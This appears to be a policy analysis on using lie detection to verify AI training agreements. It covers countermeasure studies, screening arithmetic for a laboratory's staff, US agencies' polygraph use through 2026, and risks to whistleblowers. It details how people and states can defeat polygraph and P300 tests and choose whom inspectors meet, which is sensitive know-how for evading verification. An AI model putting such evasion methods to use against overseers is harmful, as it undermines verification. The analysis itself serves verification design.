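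This approach only works if the engineer says something she can check. "I have never worked on an undeclared training run" gives her almost nothing to check. She would do better to ask where he worked in December, with whom and on which jobs, and then compare his answers with his colleagues' accounts and the data centre's records.

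## How tests are defeated, and what a state can add

Most accuracy figures for lie tests come from people who had not been taught to beat the tests. An engineer hiding a training run would have good reason to learn how, and people in laboratory studies learn very quickly.

### What a little training does

A comparison question test depends on which questions produce the stronger reactions. The National Research Council concluded that people can consciously alter every reaction the polygraph records, by physical or mental means. Much of the evidence comes from Charles Honts, who otherwise defends the polygraph's accuracy. In an experiment he published with David Raskin and John Kircher in 1994, volunteers who had committed a mock crime received brief training in either a physical or a mental countermeasure. The two kinds worked equally well, and about half the people who used them beat the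 test.

The effect in a real examination might be larger or smaller. The volunteers had little at stake, and the National Research Council wanted other laboratories to confirm the results, since most came from Honts and his colleagues. The council found no study of people with extensive training and a strong motive, the people a verifier would worry about most. It also asked federal agencies for classified research on countermeasures, and they showed it none. Drugs seem to be less of a threat. One early experiment found that a tranquilliser made people harder to detect, but a later one found no effect from the same drug or two others.

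Recognition tests have a similar weakness, because they compare the examinee's reaction to the critical detail with reactions to irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant details also become meaningful to the examinee, the difference shrinks. Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004), in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, tried this against the brain-wave version of the test with 33 students. The test detected 9 of the 11 students who committed a mock crime and took it in the ordinary way, but only 2 of the 11 who committed the crime and learned covert responses to the irrelevant details before the test. It wrongly flagged one of the 11 innocent students.

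In a second experiment, students tried to hide their own birth dates once a week for three weeks. The test caught 12 of 13 in the first week and 6 of 12 in the second, when they used countermeasures. In the third week the researchers told them to stop, but the test still caught only 7 of 12. In a separate group that repeated the test without learning countermeasures, it caught over 90% every week. Practicing countermeasures therefore seems to have some lasting effect.

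Countermeasures reduced accuracy most in an fMRI experiment. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) used fMRI to detect whether people were concealing a date they knew. The test identified all of them when they used no countermeasures and 33% when they did. The experiment was small. Companies had been selling fMRI lie detection tests for about five years before anyone published a study of whether people could beat them.

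The results for skin conductance are more mixed. According to *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, the first published study found no effect. In another early study, people became easier to detect if they aimed the countermeasure at the critical detail, but harder to detect if they used it throughout the test.

### Spotting countermeasures and designing around them

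Polygraph examiners often say they can tell when someone is using countermeasures. One early study supported this claim, but according to the National Research Council, later work by the same group found that examiners detected countermeasures poorly. Motion sensors can pick up some physical countermeasures, but there is no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones.

Countermeasures to P300 tests usually slow people's button presses, which can help examiners detect them. When Rosenfeld and colleagues tested students on their birth dates, response times revealed the countermeasure users in the second week. By the third week their times had returned to normal, but the test still missed 5 of the 12. In the mock-crime experiment, response times overlapped too much for the researchers to be confident whether any one person had used countermeasures.

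Even a confirmed countermeasure is weak evidence of guilt, because honest people who are afraid of failing use countermeasures too. In one of Honts's polygraph experiments, 68% of guilty volunteers said they had tried one, but so did 46% of innocent volunteers. At those rates, learning that someone tried a countermeasure would multiply the odds of guilt by only about 1.5.

Redesigning the test has worked better. In the older P300 test, the examinee had to check whether each item was a target that needed a different button, which drew attention away from the critical detail. *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception* (Rosenfeld, 2019) describes a newer design, the complex trial protocol. The examinee only acknowledges each item, then a second or two later decides which button to press for an unrelated string of numbers. This should leave more attention for the critical detail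 and produce a larger P300.

Rosenfeld's laboratory tested the new design on birth dates and then on a mock theft. Two independent teams later tested it on people's own family names. Lukács, Weiss and colleagues reported their test in *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol* (2016), and a Canadian team reported theirs in *An independent validation of the EEG-based complex trial protocol* (2021).

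| Experiment | Caught without countermeasures | Caught with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Birth dates, Rosenfeld | 11 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Mock theft, Rosenfeld | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Family names, Lukács and colleagues | 14 of 15 | 26 of 31 |
| Family names, *An independent validation* | 15 of 16 | 14 of 15 |

The combined figures are 91% without countermeasures and 90% with them, which is impressive after the 2004 results. But three of the four experiments were fairly easy, because people recognise their own names more strongly than a detail of a crime. Better training also makes countermeasures somewhat more effective. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) describes a study in which people learned to use countermeasures without slowing down, and detection fell from over 90% to just over 80%.

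The new design is much weaker when the examiner doesn't know the right answer and is using the test to find it. The examiner then has to look for the item that produces the largest P300, and an examinee can try to make a false item produce it. Lukács and colleagues found that 13 of the 31 people who used countermeasures would have led the examiner to a wrong item, compared with 1 of the 15 guilty people who used none. If a verifier used this method to choose among five suspicious sites, a well-prepared accomplice might send the inspectors to the wrong one. Rosenfeld suspects that this countermeasure is difficult and takes a lot of practice, but a government could provide that practice more easily than a burglar could get it.

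Other tests measure signals that are harder to disguise. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, told people during the test how well they were hiding what they knew, and measured how their brains reacted to this feedback. Countermeasures weakened the usual recognition signal, but the reaction to the feedback still gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.86.

### Spies who passed

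Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and at least ten of the agents he betrayed were executed. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, according to a 1994 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He does not seem to have used any special technique. FBI examiners who later reread the 1986 charts thought one of his reactions was deceptive and that the CIA had never resolved it. So the examiner may have been more at fault than the machine, although it is easier to see deception in a chart when you already suspect the man of spying.

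Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years until her arrest in 2001. She passed a polygraph test in 1994, according to a review of her case by the Defense Department's inspector general. She said Cuban intelligence had trained her to beat the test.

These cases prove that a spy can pass, with or without training, but they don't show how often spies do. Nobody knows how many spies have been tested, how many passed and were never caught, or how many people decided not to spy because they expected a test. The polygraph has also had successes. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, did badly on routine tests in late 1995, which helped start the investigation that led to his arrest for spying for Russia a year later. Agencies have reasons to keep both their failures and their successes secret, so famous cases are a poor sample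 of either.

### What a government can do that a lone spy can't

Ames was working against his employer, which could investigate him. CIA investigators came to suspect him partly because large deposits in his bank account followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. When a state violates a treaty, the employer itself has something to hide. It controls the bank records and the diaries, and it may also choose whom the verifier meets.

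Cuba gives some idea of what a government can achieve. In 1987 the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and revealed that nearly all the agents the CIA thought it had recruited in Cuba were working for the Cuban government. Some of them had passed CIA polygraph tests. It is unclear how much training helped them pass and how much careless examiners did, but Cuba had deceived the CIA with many agents at once, over many years.

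A government can start by selecting people who are good at passing. Suppose a test catches 80% of liars. If the other 20% pass by luck, and would probably fail next time, the government gains nothing by testing people in advance. But if the same people always pass, the government can buy the same equipment, find out who they are, and present only them, so that the verifier catches nobody. Passing probably depends partly on luck and partly on the person, but there is little research on how much each matters. According to the National Research Council, two experiments found that a recognition test was less likely to detect people whose sweating rarely fluctuates on its own, but a later study of the comparison question test found no such difference.

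It can also give them much more practice than any volunteer has had. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (2023) describes a test that uses eye movements to detect whether people recognise a face. Individual feedback helped people learn to thwart the test, although a classifier could still detect recognition. According to the study, guilty people are highly unlikely to get such thorough training in practice. That is reasonable for an ordinary criminal, but a government could train its officials for months. It would probably also know exactly what to practise, since states would want to agree on the testing procedure before letting anyone use it on their officials.

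The government can also promote an official who passes the test and punish the family of one who talks. An inspector from another country could offer him asylum at most, and he would have to believe that she could get his family out.

However, training people to beat lie tests reveals that there is something to hide. An engineer whose manager sends him on such a course learns this even if he didn't know it before, and the instructors know it too. A careful government would therefore train only people who already knew about the violation, and would try to keep that group small.

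### People who have nothing to lie about

For everyone else, the simplest defence is ignorance. During the Second World War, thousands of people worked at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. Many of the operators were young women just out of school. Their supervisors taught them to keep the needles on a set of dials in the right place, but did not tell them what the machines were for. Most found out in August 1945, when the United States announced that it had bombed Hiroshima.

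Any of these women could have denied helping to build an atomic bomb and passed even a perfect lie detection test, because she would have believed what she said. A recognition test or a brain scan would not have exposed her either, because she had no memory of the secret.

A company would have to hide much less from its staff than the Manhattan Project did. Its engineers could know that they were training a large model, as long as they believed the company had declared it. Only the few people who had seen both the declaration and the real schedule would know that the declaration was false. If the verifier asked the rest whether they had worked on an undeclared training run, they would sincerely say no.

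A government can't hide a secret programme's purpose from everyone who works on it. Scientists find it hard to solve problems together when they don't know what they are making, which is why Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Someone also has to give the orders and write the false declaration. A secret programme will therefore always include some people who could fail a lie test.

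Uninformed staff can still be useful witnesses if the verifier asks about facts instead of guilt. The Oak Ridge operators could have described rows of enormous machines with magnets strong enough to pull at their hairpins, and a physicist might have guessed what the machines were for. An engineer who thinks his training run is legal has no reason to hide when it started or how many chips it used, and the verifier can compare his answers with the declaration. To keep his answers from exposing a false declaration, the company would have to deceive him about his own work. This is much harder than deceiving him about a document he has never seen, because someone who keeps 20,000 chips running for three months knows roughly how many there are.

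## Testing a whole workforce: the arithmetic

If a company is hiding a training run, most of its staff probably don't know about it. A verifier that gives everyone a lie test will therefore test mostly honest people, and even with a fairly low false positive rate, more honest employees than accomplices can fail. Agencies that look for spies among their own employees face an extreme version of the same problem.

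### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagines a government that gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which is more than it expects the polygraph to achieve in practice. The results depend on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Others who fail | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
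| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to flag few innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

The first cutoff flags 1,606 people, only 8 of whom are spies. The second flags a manageable 41 but misses 8 of the 10 spies.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who fails is a spy. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *fp* the false positive rate, then

P(spy, given a failure) = *sb* / [*sb* + *fp*(1 − *b*)]

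The top of the fraction is the share of all employees who are spies and fail, and the bottom is the share of all employees who fail. For the first cutoff, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.80 and *fp* is 1,598/9,990, or about 0.16. The fraction is 0.0008/0.1606, so about 1 in 200 of those who fail are spies. For the second cutoff, it is 2 in 41, or about 5%.

These chances are so low because very few employees are spies. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A liar is five times as likely to fail as a truthful person (0.80/0.16), so a failure raises the odds to 5 to 999. If the government gave the same test to criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty, a failure would raise the odds of guilt from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1. In that group, 83% of those who failed would be guilty.

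A pass is also weak evidence. It lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200 with the first cutoff, and only to about 1 in 1,250 with the second. The second cutoff classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everybody innocent without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

A less accurate test makes the tradeoff worse. If the cutoff still catches 80% of spies, the National Research Council calculates that a test with an area of 0.80 would flag about 450 innocent people for each spy caught, and a test with an area of 0.70 would flag about 630. Agencies seem to avoid this by setting cutoffs that flag few people. The US Defense Department reported in 2001 that about 3% of the people in one set of 8,784 tests had reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. The council estimated that a test that flags so few people would catch 48%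 of major violators if its area were 0.90, and only 25% if it were 0.80.

Doctors face low base rates too, and they often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, as when a biopsy follows a mammogram. But the council found no lie test accurate enough to serve as the second test, so the second stage has to be an ordinary investigation. Repeating the polygraph would help only if different innocent people failed the second time.

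### Judging the organisation instead

As Orlansky argued in 1962, it is easier to look for a violation in a group than to judge one person. A verifier of AI limits can check whether more people fail a lie-detector test than would in a compliant organisation.

Suppose the verifier tests *n* people and a share *a* of them are accomplices who deny the violation. Each of the *na* accomplices fails with probability *s*, and each of the *n*(1 − *a*) others fails with probability *fp*. The expected number of failures is

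*n*[*as* + (1 − *a*)*fp*] = *n*[*fp* + *a*(*s* − *fp*)]

A compliant organisation produces *n* × *fp* failures on average, and each accomplice among those tested raises that average by *s* − *fp*. If the results are independent, the number of failures at a compliant organisation has a standard deviation of √[*n* × *fp*(1 − *fp*)].

Take a laboratory with 300 staff, roughly as many people as the GPT-4 paper lists. With the same test as before (*s* = 0.80 and *fp* = 0.16), each accomplice adds 0.64 failures:

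| People tested | Expected failures if compliant | With 15 accomplices on the staff | If everybody lies | Standard deviation if compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random | 4.8 | 5.8 | 24 | 2.0 |
| All 300 | 48 | 57.6 | 240 | 6.3 |

If everybody is lying, 30 tests are more than enough to detect it. But 15 accomplices add only about one failure on average to a sample of 30, which is half a standard deviation, and about one time in five the sample includes none of them.

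Testing all 300 people helps only modestly, because the expected number of failures is 48 at a compliant laboratory and 57.6 at one with 15 accomplices, a gap of only 1.5 standard deviations. If the verifier accused the laboratory whenever at least 53 people failed, it would catch about 79% of laboratories with 15 accomplices and wrongly accuse about 24% of compliant ones, which is slightly worse than the test does on a single person. If it required at least 59 failures, it would wrongly accuse only about 5% of compliant laboratories but catch only about 44% of violators. A verifier that tested 20 compliant laboratories a year would still wrongly accuse about one of them.

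These figures assume an area of 0.90. At 0.80, a cutoff that still caught 80% of liars would flag about 36% of truthful people. A compliant laboratory would then produce about 109 failures, with a standard deviation of 8.3, and the 15 accomplices would add fewer than 7.

A stricter cutoff for each person can make the total number of failures more informative, because most of the chance variation comes from innocent people who fail. With the cutoff that flags 20% of liars and 0.4% of truthful people, a compliant laboratory produces about 1.2 failures on average, and one with 15 accomplices produces about 4.1. A verifier that accuses any laboratory with at least 4 failures catches about 60% of the violators and wrongly accuses about 3% of the compliant laboratories. But this depends on a precise estimate of a very low false positive rate. If the real rate were 1%, the verifier would wrongly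 accuse about 35% of the compliant laboratories.

Bystanders make accomplices harder to detect. If the same 15 accomplices worked among 3,000 people, they would still add 9.6 expected failures, but the standard deviation of the total would be about 20. The verifier would do better to test fewer people who are more likely to know about a violation. If it could identify 30 people in key positions, 10 of them accomplices, it would expect 11.2 failures, compared with 4.8 if none were accomplices, a gap of about three standard deviations. The verifier would need some idea of who would have to be involved in a violation, which it might get from the laboratory's records.

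Even if the total number of failures clearly pointed to a violation, it wouldn't identify the people responsible. At the laboratory with 15 accomplices, about 58 people would fail, and about 46 of them would be innocent.

### Errors that the whole staff shares

This arithmetic assumes that the verifier knows the false positive rate and that the results are independent of each other. Neither assumption is likely to be true of the polygraph.

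The National Research Council describes a study in which six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 charts on an eight-category scale. If each had used the same point on the scale as a cutoff, the interpreter most reluctant to call someone deceptive would have flagged 27% of the innocent people, and the least reluctant 76%. Several interpreters can reduce this problem by reading each chart separately and averaging their judgments, since their individual quirks tend to cancel out. But the council points out that averaging can't remove an error they all get from the same scoring instructions. It also can't remove a reaction shared by all the staff being tested, for instance because a rival government accused their laboratory on television the night before.

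Suppose the verifier knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.13 and 0.19. A compliant staff of 300 would then produce between 39 and 57 failures on average. If the rate were 0.16, a laboratory with 15 accomplices would be expected to produce almost exactly as many failures as the top of this range. If the rate were 0.13, the same laboratory would produce about 49 failures, which is within the range expected from a compliant staff.

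Testing more people doesn't solve this. An error of 0.03 in the false positive rate changes the expected total by 0.03*n*, while accomplices add 0.64*an*. The two are equal when *a* is 0.047. So whether the verifier tests 300 people or 30,000, uncertainty about the false positive rate can hide a conspiracy that involves less than about 5% of the staff.

If any two innocent people's results have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is √[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] times what it would be if the results were uncorrelated. With 300 people, a correlation of just 0.01 doubles it, from 6.3 to 12.7. Nobody would notice a correlation that small in a study of 50 volunteers.

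The verifier could try to measure the false positive rate by having the same examiners test a comparison group, such as engineers at a laboratory in its own country that it knows is compliant. This would account for errors in scoring, provided the examiners didn't know which group each chart came from. But those engineers would probably be less frightened, because they wouldn't be facing officials from a rival state. The National Research Council found that the evidence gives no basis for confidence that the polygraph's accuracy stays the same across different groups of people or ways of giving the test.

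A government could also train all its accomplices to beat the test. If training lowered the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.40, the 15 accomplices would add only 3.6 failures to the total. If it lowered the sensitivity to 0.16, the false-positive rate, they would add none, and no number of tests would reveal them.

### When the prover chooses the sample

If the prover chooses 30 people who know nothing about the violation, *a* is zero for that group, so the verifier should expect 4.8 failures, as it would at a compliant laboratory.

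The prover can get this result even if it chooses only who is excused. Suppose an agreement lets it excuse one employee in twenty from testing, for illness or to protect military secrets. At a laboratory with 300 staff, that is 15 people, enough to include every accomplice. To rely on the total, a verifier would therefore have to choose the names itself and allow very few exceptions.

Testing a whole workforce would also require a complete staff list, which the prover would normally supply. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their jobs require, and comparing the number of people in each role with what is normal. They also note that members of an incomplete or false group could report the deception. These checks might well expose a laboratory that had left out half its engineers, but they would be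 much less likely to reveal 15 missing people, especially if those people officially worked for a ministry or another company. A substitute who sincerely thought he was on the right list would also not know of any deception to report.

### One witness with documents

Suppose one employee gives the verifier an invoice for 20,000 chips and the address of an undeclared site where the company installed them. The verifier doesn't need a false positive rate to interpret this. It can ask the supplier about the invoice, compare the chips' serial numbers with other records and ask to visit the site.

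Bayes' rule allows a rough comparison between the test results and a witness with documents. Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance that the laboratory is in violation at 10%. At least 59 failures out of 300 would be about nine times as likely at a laboratory with 15 accomplices as at a compliant one (44% against 5%), so that result would raise the chance to about 50%. Now suppose, using invented figures, that a violating laboratory has a 10% chance each year of producing a witness whose documents survive checking, and that a compliant one has a 0.1% chance of producing a witness whose forged documents survive it. A single witness whose documents survived checking would then raise the chance of a violation from 10% to about 92%.

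A negative result from the pooled test is stronger evidence of compliance than the absence of a witness. On the same assumptions, a year without a witness would lower the chance of a violation only from 10% to about 9%, because most violating laboratories wouldn't produce one. Fewer than 59 failures on the pooled test would lower it to about 6%, if the verifier knew the false positive rate and had tested everyone.

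The witness's evidence is strong because the verifier can check it. Without checks, a fabricator like Curveball could mislead the verifier. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that financial rewards could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation.

A high number of failures could still be a reason to investigate further. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious part of the organisation more closely, then use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand that the prover turn off some or all of its clusters. A pooled polygraph result would probably justify the first two steps but not the last, since turning off a cluster is very expensive and a shared error could easily have produced the result. The National Research Council similarly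 recommends that agencies treat an individual's failed screening test only as a reason for further investigation.

### How accurate a lie test would have to be

The rarer liars are, the lower the test's false positive rate (*fp*) has to be. Let *b* be the share of people who are lying and *s* the test's sensitivity, the share of liars it catches. Someone who fails is more likely than not to be lying if *sb* is greater than *fp*(1 − *b*), so the false positive rate has to be below *sb*/(1 − *b*). With 10 spies among 10,000 people and a sensitivity of 80%, that limit is 0.08%, or 1 truthful person in 1,250. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, meeting the limit requires an area under the ROC curve of about 0.998.

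Finding 15 accomplices among 300 people is less demanding. If the test detects 80% of accomplices, its false positive rate has to be below about 4.2% for a person who fails to be more likely than not an accomplice. At 4%, counting failures would also work fairly well, since a compliant laboratory would produce 12 on average and one with 15 accomplices about 23. A verifier that accused any laboratory with 18 or more failures would catch about 95% of those with 15 accomplices and wrongly accuse about 6% of compliant ones. A test with 80% sensitivity and a 4% false positive rate has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.97.

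That accuracy would have to hold for people whose government had prepared them for the test. The verifier would also need to know the false positive rate to within about a percentage point, because each point changes the expected total by 3. A smaller conspiracy would require a much better test. With only 5 accomplices among the 300, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.3% to get similar results, and that requires an area of about 0.99.

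The polygraph falls well short of this. The middle half of the results in the National Research Council's review had areas under the ROC curve between 0.81 and 0.91, and accuracy in real investigations is probably lower.

Recognition tests come closer, if the verifier has secret details to ask about. In the earlier example, with five questions and a cutoff of four, the test flagged 0.7% of engineers who didn't know the details and 53% of those who did. At those rates, a compliant staff of 300 would produce about 2 positive results, compared with about 10 if 15 of the 300 knew. The verifier would also know the false positive rate in advance, if the details had not leaked to the rest of the staff.

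## How institutions have used and misused lie tests

The National Research Council reviewed the polygraph for the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. The department's response is a good case study of whether evidence about a lie test changes how institutions use it.

### The Energy Department's programme

Until 1999 the Energy Department used the polygraph only to investigate specific incidents. In 1998 American officials obtained intelligence suggesting that China had stolen secrets from its laboratories. They came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. A department contractor tested Lee in December 1998 and judged him truthful, but the FBI later disputed that reading of the charts. Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never charged him with espionage.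 He pleaded guilty to one count.

The department began screening its staff in March 1999. The number of people it planned to test, or had to test, changed repeatedly over the next seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*:

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening | About 800 |
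| August 1999 | The department proposes an expansion | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress orders a larger one | 13,000 |
| April 2003 | The department proposes to keep screening | Potentially over 20,000 |
| September 2003 | The deputy secretary recommends a cut | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | The department ends routine screening | 2,000 to 2,500 |

Congress was keener on the polygraph than the Energy Department was. After laboratory staff protested, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December 1999 that testing 800 people would be enough. But Congress had just made the programme compulsory. In 2000 Congress expanded the programme again, even though its own Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1983 that there was not enough evidence to establish that polygraph screening worked.

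In 2001 Congress told the Department of Energy to design a new polygraph programme that took account of the National Research Council's forthcoming report. The report concluded that screening was too inaccurate to rely on, but in April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham decided to keep it. He argued that the department used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, the only use the council had been willing to accept. The two senior members of the Senate's energy committee, a Republican and a Democrat, criticised the decision. By September Abraham's deputy was recommending a much smaller programme.

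Under the 2006 rule, the department needed one of five reasons to test someone, such as signs of unreported contact with a foreign power. Another was random selection, so an employee could be tested without being under suspicion. Officials defended random testing by citing the council's view that it probably deters people better than testing on a fixed schedule.

The evidence probably changed practice here, since the department ended up testing about a tenth of the people it might have tested under Abraham's plan. But this took more than three years, and the critics had unusual influence. They included nuclear weapons scientists whom the government could not easily replace, and both senators represented New Mexico, where two of the three laboratories have their headquarters.

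The review had less effect elsewhere. In 2008 the Pentagon expanded its own screening and, according to press reports, planned to give hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan. Stephen Fienberg, who had led the council's review, called this a mockery of what it had advocated.

An agency that uses the polygraph to get admissions can keep testing even if it accepts that the charts are unreliable, so some agencies had little reason to respond to the evidence on accuracy. The Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, cared more about what people admitted during a test than about the result.

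### Tests for leaks and loyalty

Since early 2025, several American agencies have used the polygraph to look for employees who talk to journalists. The Department of Homeland Security added questions about leaks to its tests in March 2025, after officials complained that someone was revealing immigration raids in advance. "We can, should, and will polygraph personnel," the department said, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI is the latest agency to deploy polygraph testing in leak investigations*. The FBI confirmed that it was also testing staff and said the leaks in question could have damaged its security.

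Some of the tests concerned much less serious matters. Axios' *Trump's paranoid security state* reports that staff of the federal disaster agency had to take them after details of a meeting with the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, became public. Marcus' *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty* describes a New York Times report that FBI examiners asked a senior employee whether he or she had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. The FBI declined to comment. Michael Feinberg, a former senior agent, said the bureau had threatened him with a test over his friendship with a colleague it had fired for criticising President Trump. He resigned without taking it.

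In May 2026, MS NOW reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had ordered polygraph tests for more than two dozen members of his security detail and other staff after The Atlantic published allegations about his conduct. Patel denied the allegations and told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests". The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026) says that people familiar with the tests told The New York Times he had ordered them.

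The Pentagon's tests that summer had a stronger security justification. Someone had told journalists classified details of American weapons stockpiles during the war with Iran. About 50 members of the Joint Staff, which plans for and advises the country's top officers, had to take polygraph tests, according to The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). The Pentagon refused to discuss the tests but said it took all leaks of classified information extremely seriously. One official said there was concern that someone might be working for a foreign intelligence service, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). Two others said nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

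That result is probably weak evidence of innocence. If the examiners had used a cutoff that flags 16% of truthful people, about 8 of 50 innocent officers would have failed, and the chance of all 50 passing would have been about 1 in 6,000. They therefore probably used a much more lenient cutoff. With one that flags only 0.4% of truthful people, an example from the National Research Council, all 50 would pass about 82% of the time if nobody had leaked. But a leaker would also pass 80% of the time, so the result would barely reduce the suspicion that one of them had leaked.

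The Pentagon had done something similar in early 1982, although news reports described testing on this scale as rare or even unprecedented. The Pentagon tested about 25 senior officials to find out who had disclosed confidential information about military spending but failed to find the source, as Halloran reported in *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source*.

The threat of a test can be useful to an agency even if nobody takes one. In November 2026 the attorney general's chief of staff told political appointees at the Justice Department that one of them was a leaker. She gave them 48 hours to confess and said that anyone who did not could face a polygraph test, according to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026). A spokesperson replied that leaks about investigations could endanger public safety and national security.

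### When a senior official fails

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for access to a highly restricted intelligence programme. The agency that ran the programme required a polygraph test, which he failed in July, according to officials who spoke to Politico. On 1 August the Department of Homeland Security suspended the security clearances of at least six people who had helped arrange the test, and three days later it put them on leave.

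The suspension letters suggested that these employees had falsely told Gottumukkala that he needed to take a test. After the story came out in December, the department told Fox News that he "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph test" and that staff had organised an "unsanctioned" one. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) replied that such tests were standard for people seeking this kind of access. A later letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asked two inspectors general to examine whether illegal retaliation had occurred.

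In March 2026 the department dropped its investigation and cleared the employees, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief's failed polygraph exam* (2026). By then they had been on leave for more than seven months. Gottumukkala may well have been honest, since anxiety can make a truthful person fail. But at first the people who arranged the test suffered much more obvious consequences than he did, since he kept running the agency until February.

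FBI Director Kash Patel exempted his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior staff from having to pass the polygraph test that the FBI normally requires for access to its most sensitive secrets, according to a ProPublica investigation in Defense One, *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). The FBI denied that any of the three had failed. It first said that political appointees did not need to take the test, but four lawyers with relevant experience disagreed.

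In spring 2025, an adviser to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained to the White House that he and his team might have to take polygraph tests. The White House then temporarily stopped the tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks*. The Pentagon later drafted a plan for random tests among more than 5,000 headquarters staff, most of whom presumably lacked the adviser's influence with the White House.

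Leaders sometimes take the tests themselves. In 1982 the deputy defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, began the tests and chose to take the first one to set an example, though no outside body could have made him do it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, also took one. In 2026 the chairman did not, according to CBS News, though the reason is unclear.

### What the law allows

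The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from requiring or requesting lie tests. A narrow exception covers employees whom a company reasonably suspects of involvement in a theft or similar loss. The act doesn't protect government employees, and it lets the federal government test many contractors who work on nuclear weapons, for intelligence agencies or with top-secret information.

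An American AI company probably couldn't order its engineers to take a verifier's polygraph test unless Congress changed the law. The government could already test some engineers who work on secret contracts, but these are also the people whose knowledge it would most want to keep from a foreign inspector.

American courts usually exclude polygraph results, and in 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on using them in military trials. AM 590 The Answer's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation* cites George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who campaigns against the polygraph, as saying that courts exclude the results because the tests are unreliable and often flag truthful people. Exclusion from court gives little protection to an employee who fails a screening test, because an agency can delay a promotion or withdraw access to secrets without having to prove anything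 to a jury.

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk the AI systems that police, border and migration authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools". This would cover a system like iBorderCtrl, the animated border guard. The act allows such systems if they meet certain requirements, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

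Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. This might prevent a European company from using software that looks for nervousness in an employee's face or voice. But the act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would do little to restrain an intelligence agency. It also doesn't cover a polygraph whose charts a person scores by hand.

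### Brain scans as a reason to press harder

A lie test can also affect how interrogators treat someone. In 2008 some people argued that brain scans would make torture unnecessary, because interrogators could get the truth from a scanner. Jonathan Marks, a bioethicist at Penn State, feared that an image of a suspect's brain might instead convince interrogators that they had found a terrorist, and so become a "license for further abuse", according to Medical Xpress' *High-tech interrogations may promote abuse* (2008).

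Marks had lived in London during the IRA's bombing campaign and expected his own brain to react to the name of the explosive Semtex, so a scan might have made even him look suspicious. He also warned that people under pressure say whatever they think will make it stop. If an interrogator starts with a false positive and then gets a false confession, the confession will seem to confirm the scan.

The article reported evidence that interrogators were already scanning suspected terrorists, but described no actual case. The same process could still happen with any test interrogators trust, including a polygraph. For example, a government accused of breaking an AI agreement might test its own engineers to find someone to blame, then offer the verifier a confession from an innocent one.

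### How a test could expose the people who report violations

An AI agreement that relied on testimony would need employees to report violations. But a government could find those employees with the same lie test that a verifier uses on accomplices in a violation. For example, the equipment a verifier uses to ask an engineer whether he has worked on an undeclared training run could also be used by his employer to ask whether he has told anyone about it.

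The employer would have several advantages over the verifier. Suppose it learns that the verifier knows about a hidden cluster that only 30 employees knew about. The employer can test those 30 about a specific disclosure that it knows somebody made, while the verifier often has to test hundreds of people without knowing whether there was a violation. A whistleblower also has to face his employer's test alone, whereas an accomplice may have his government's help to prepare for the verifier's test.

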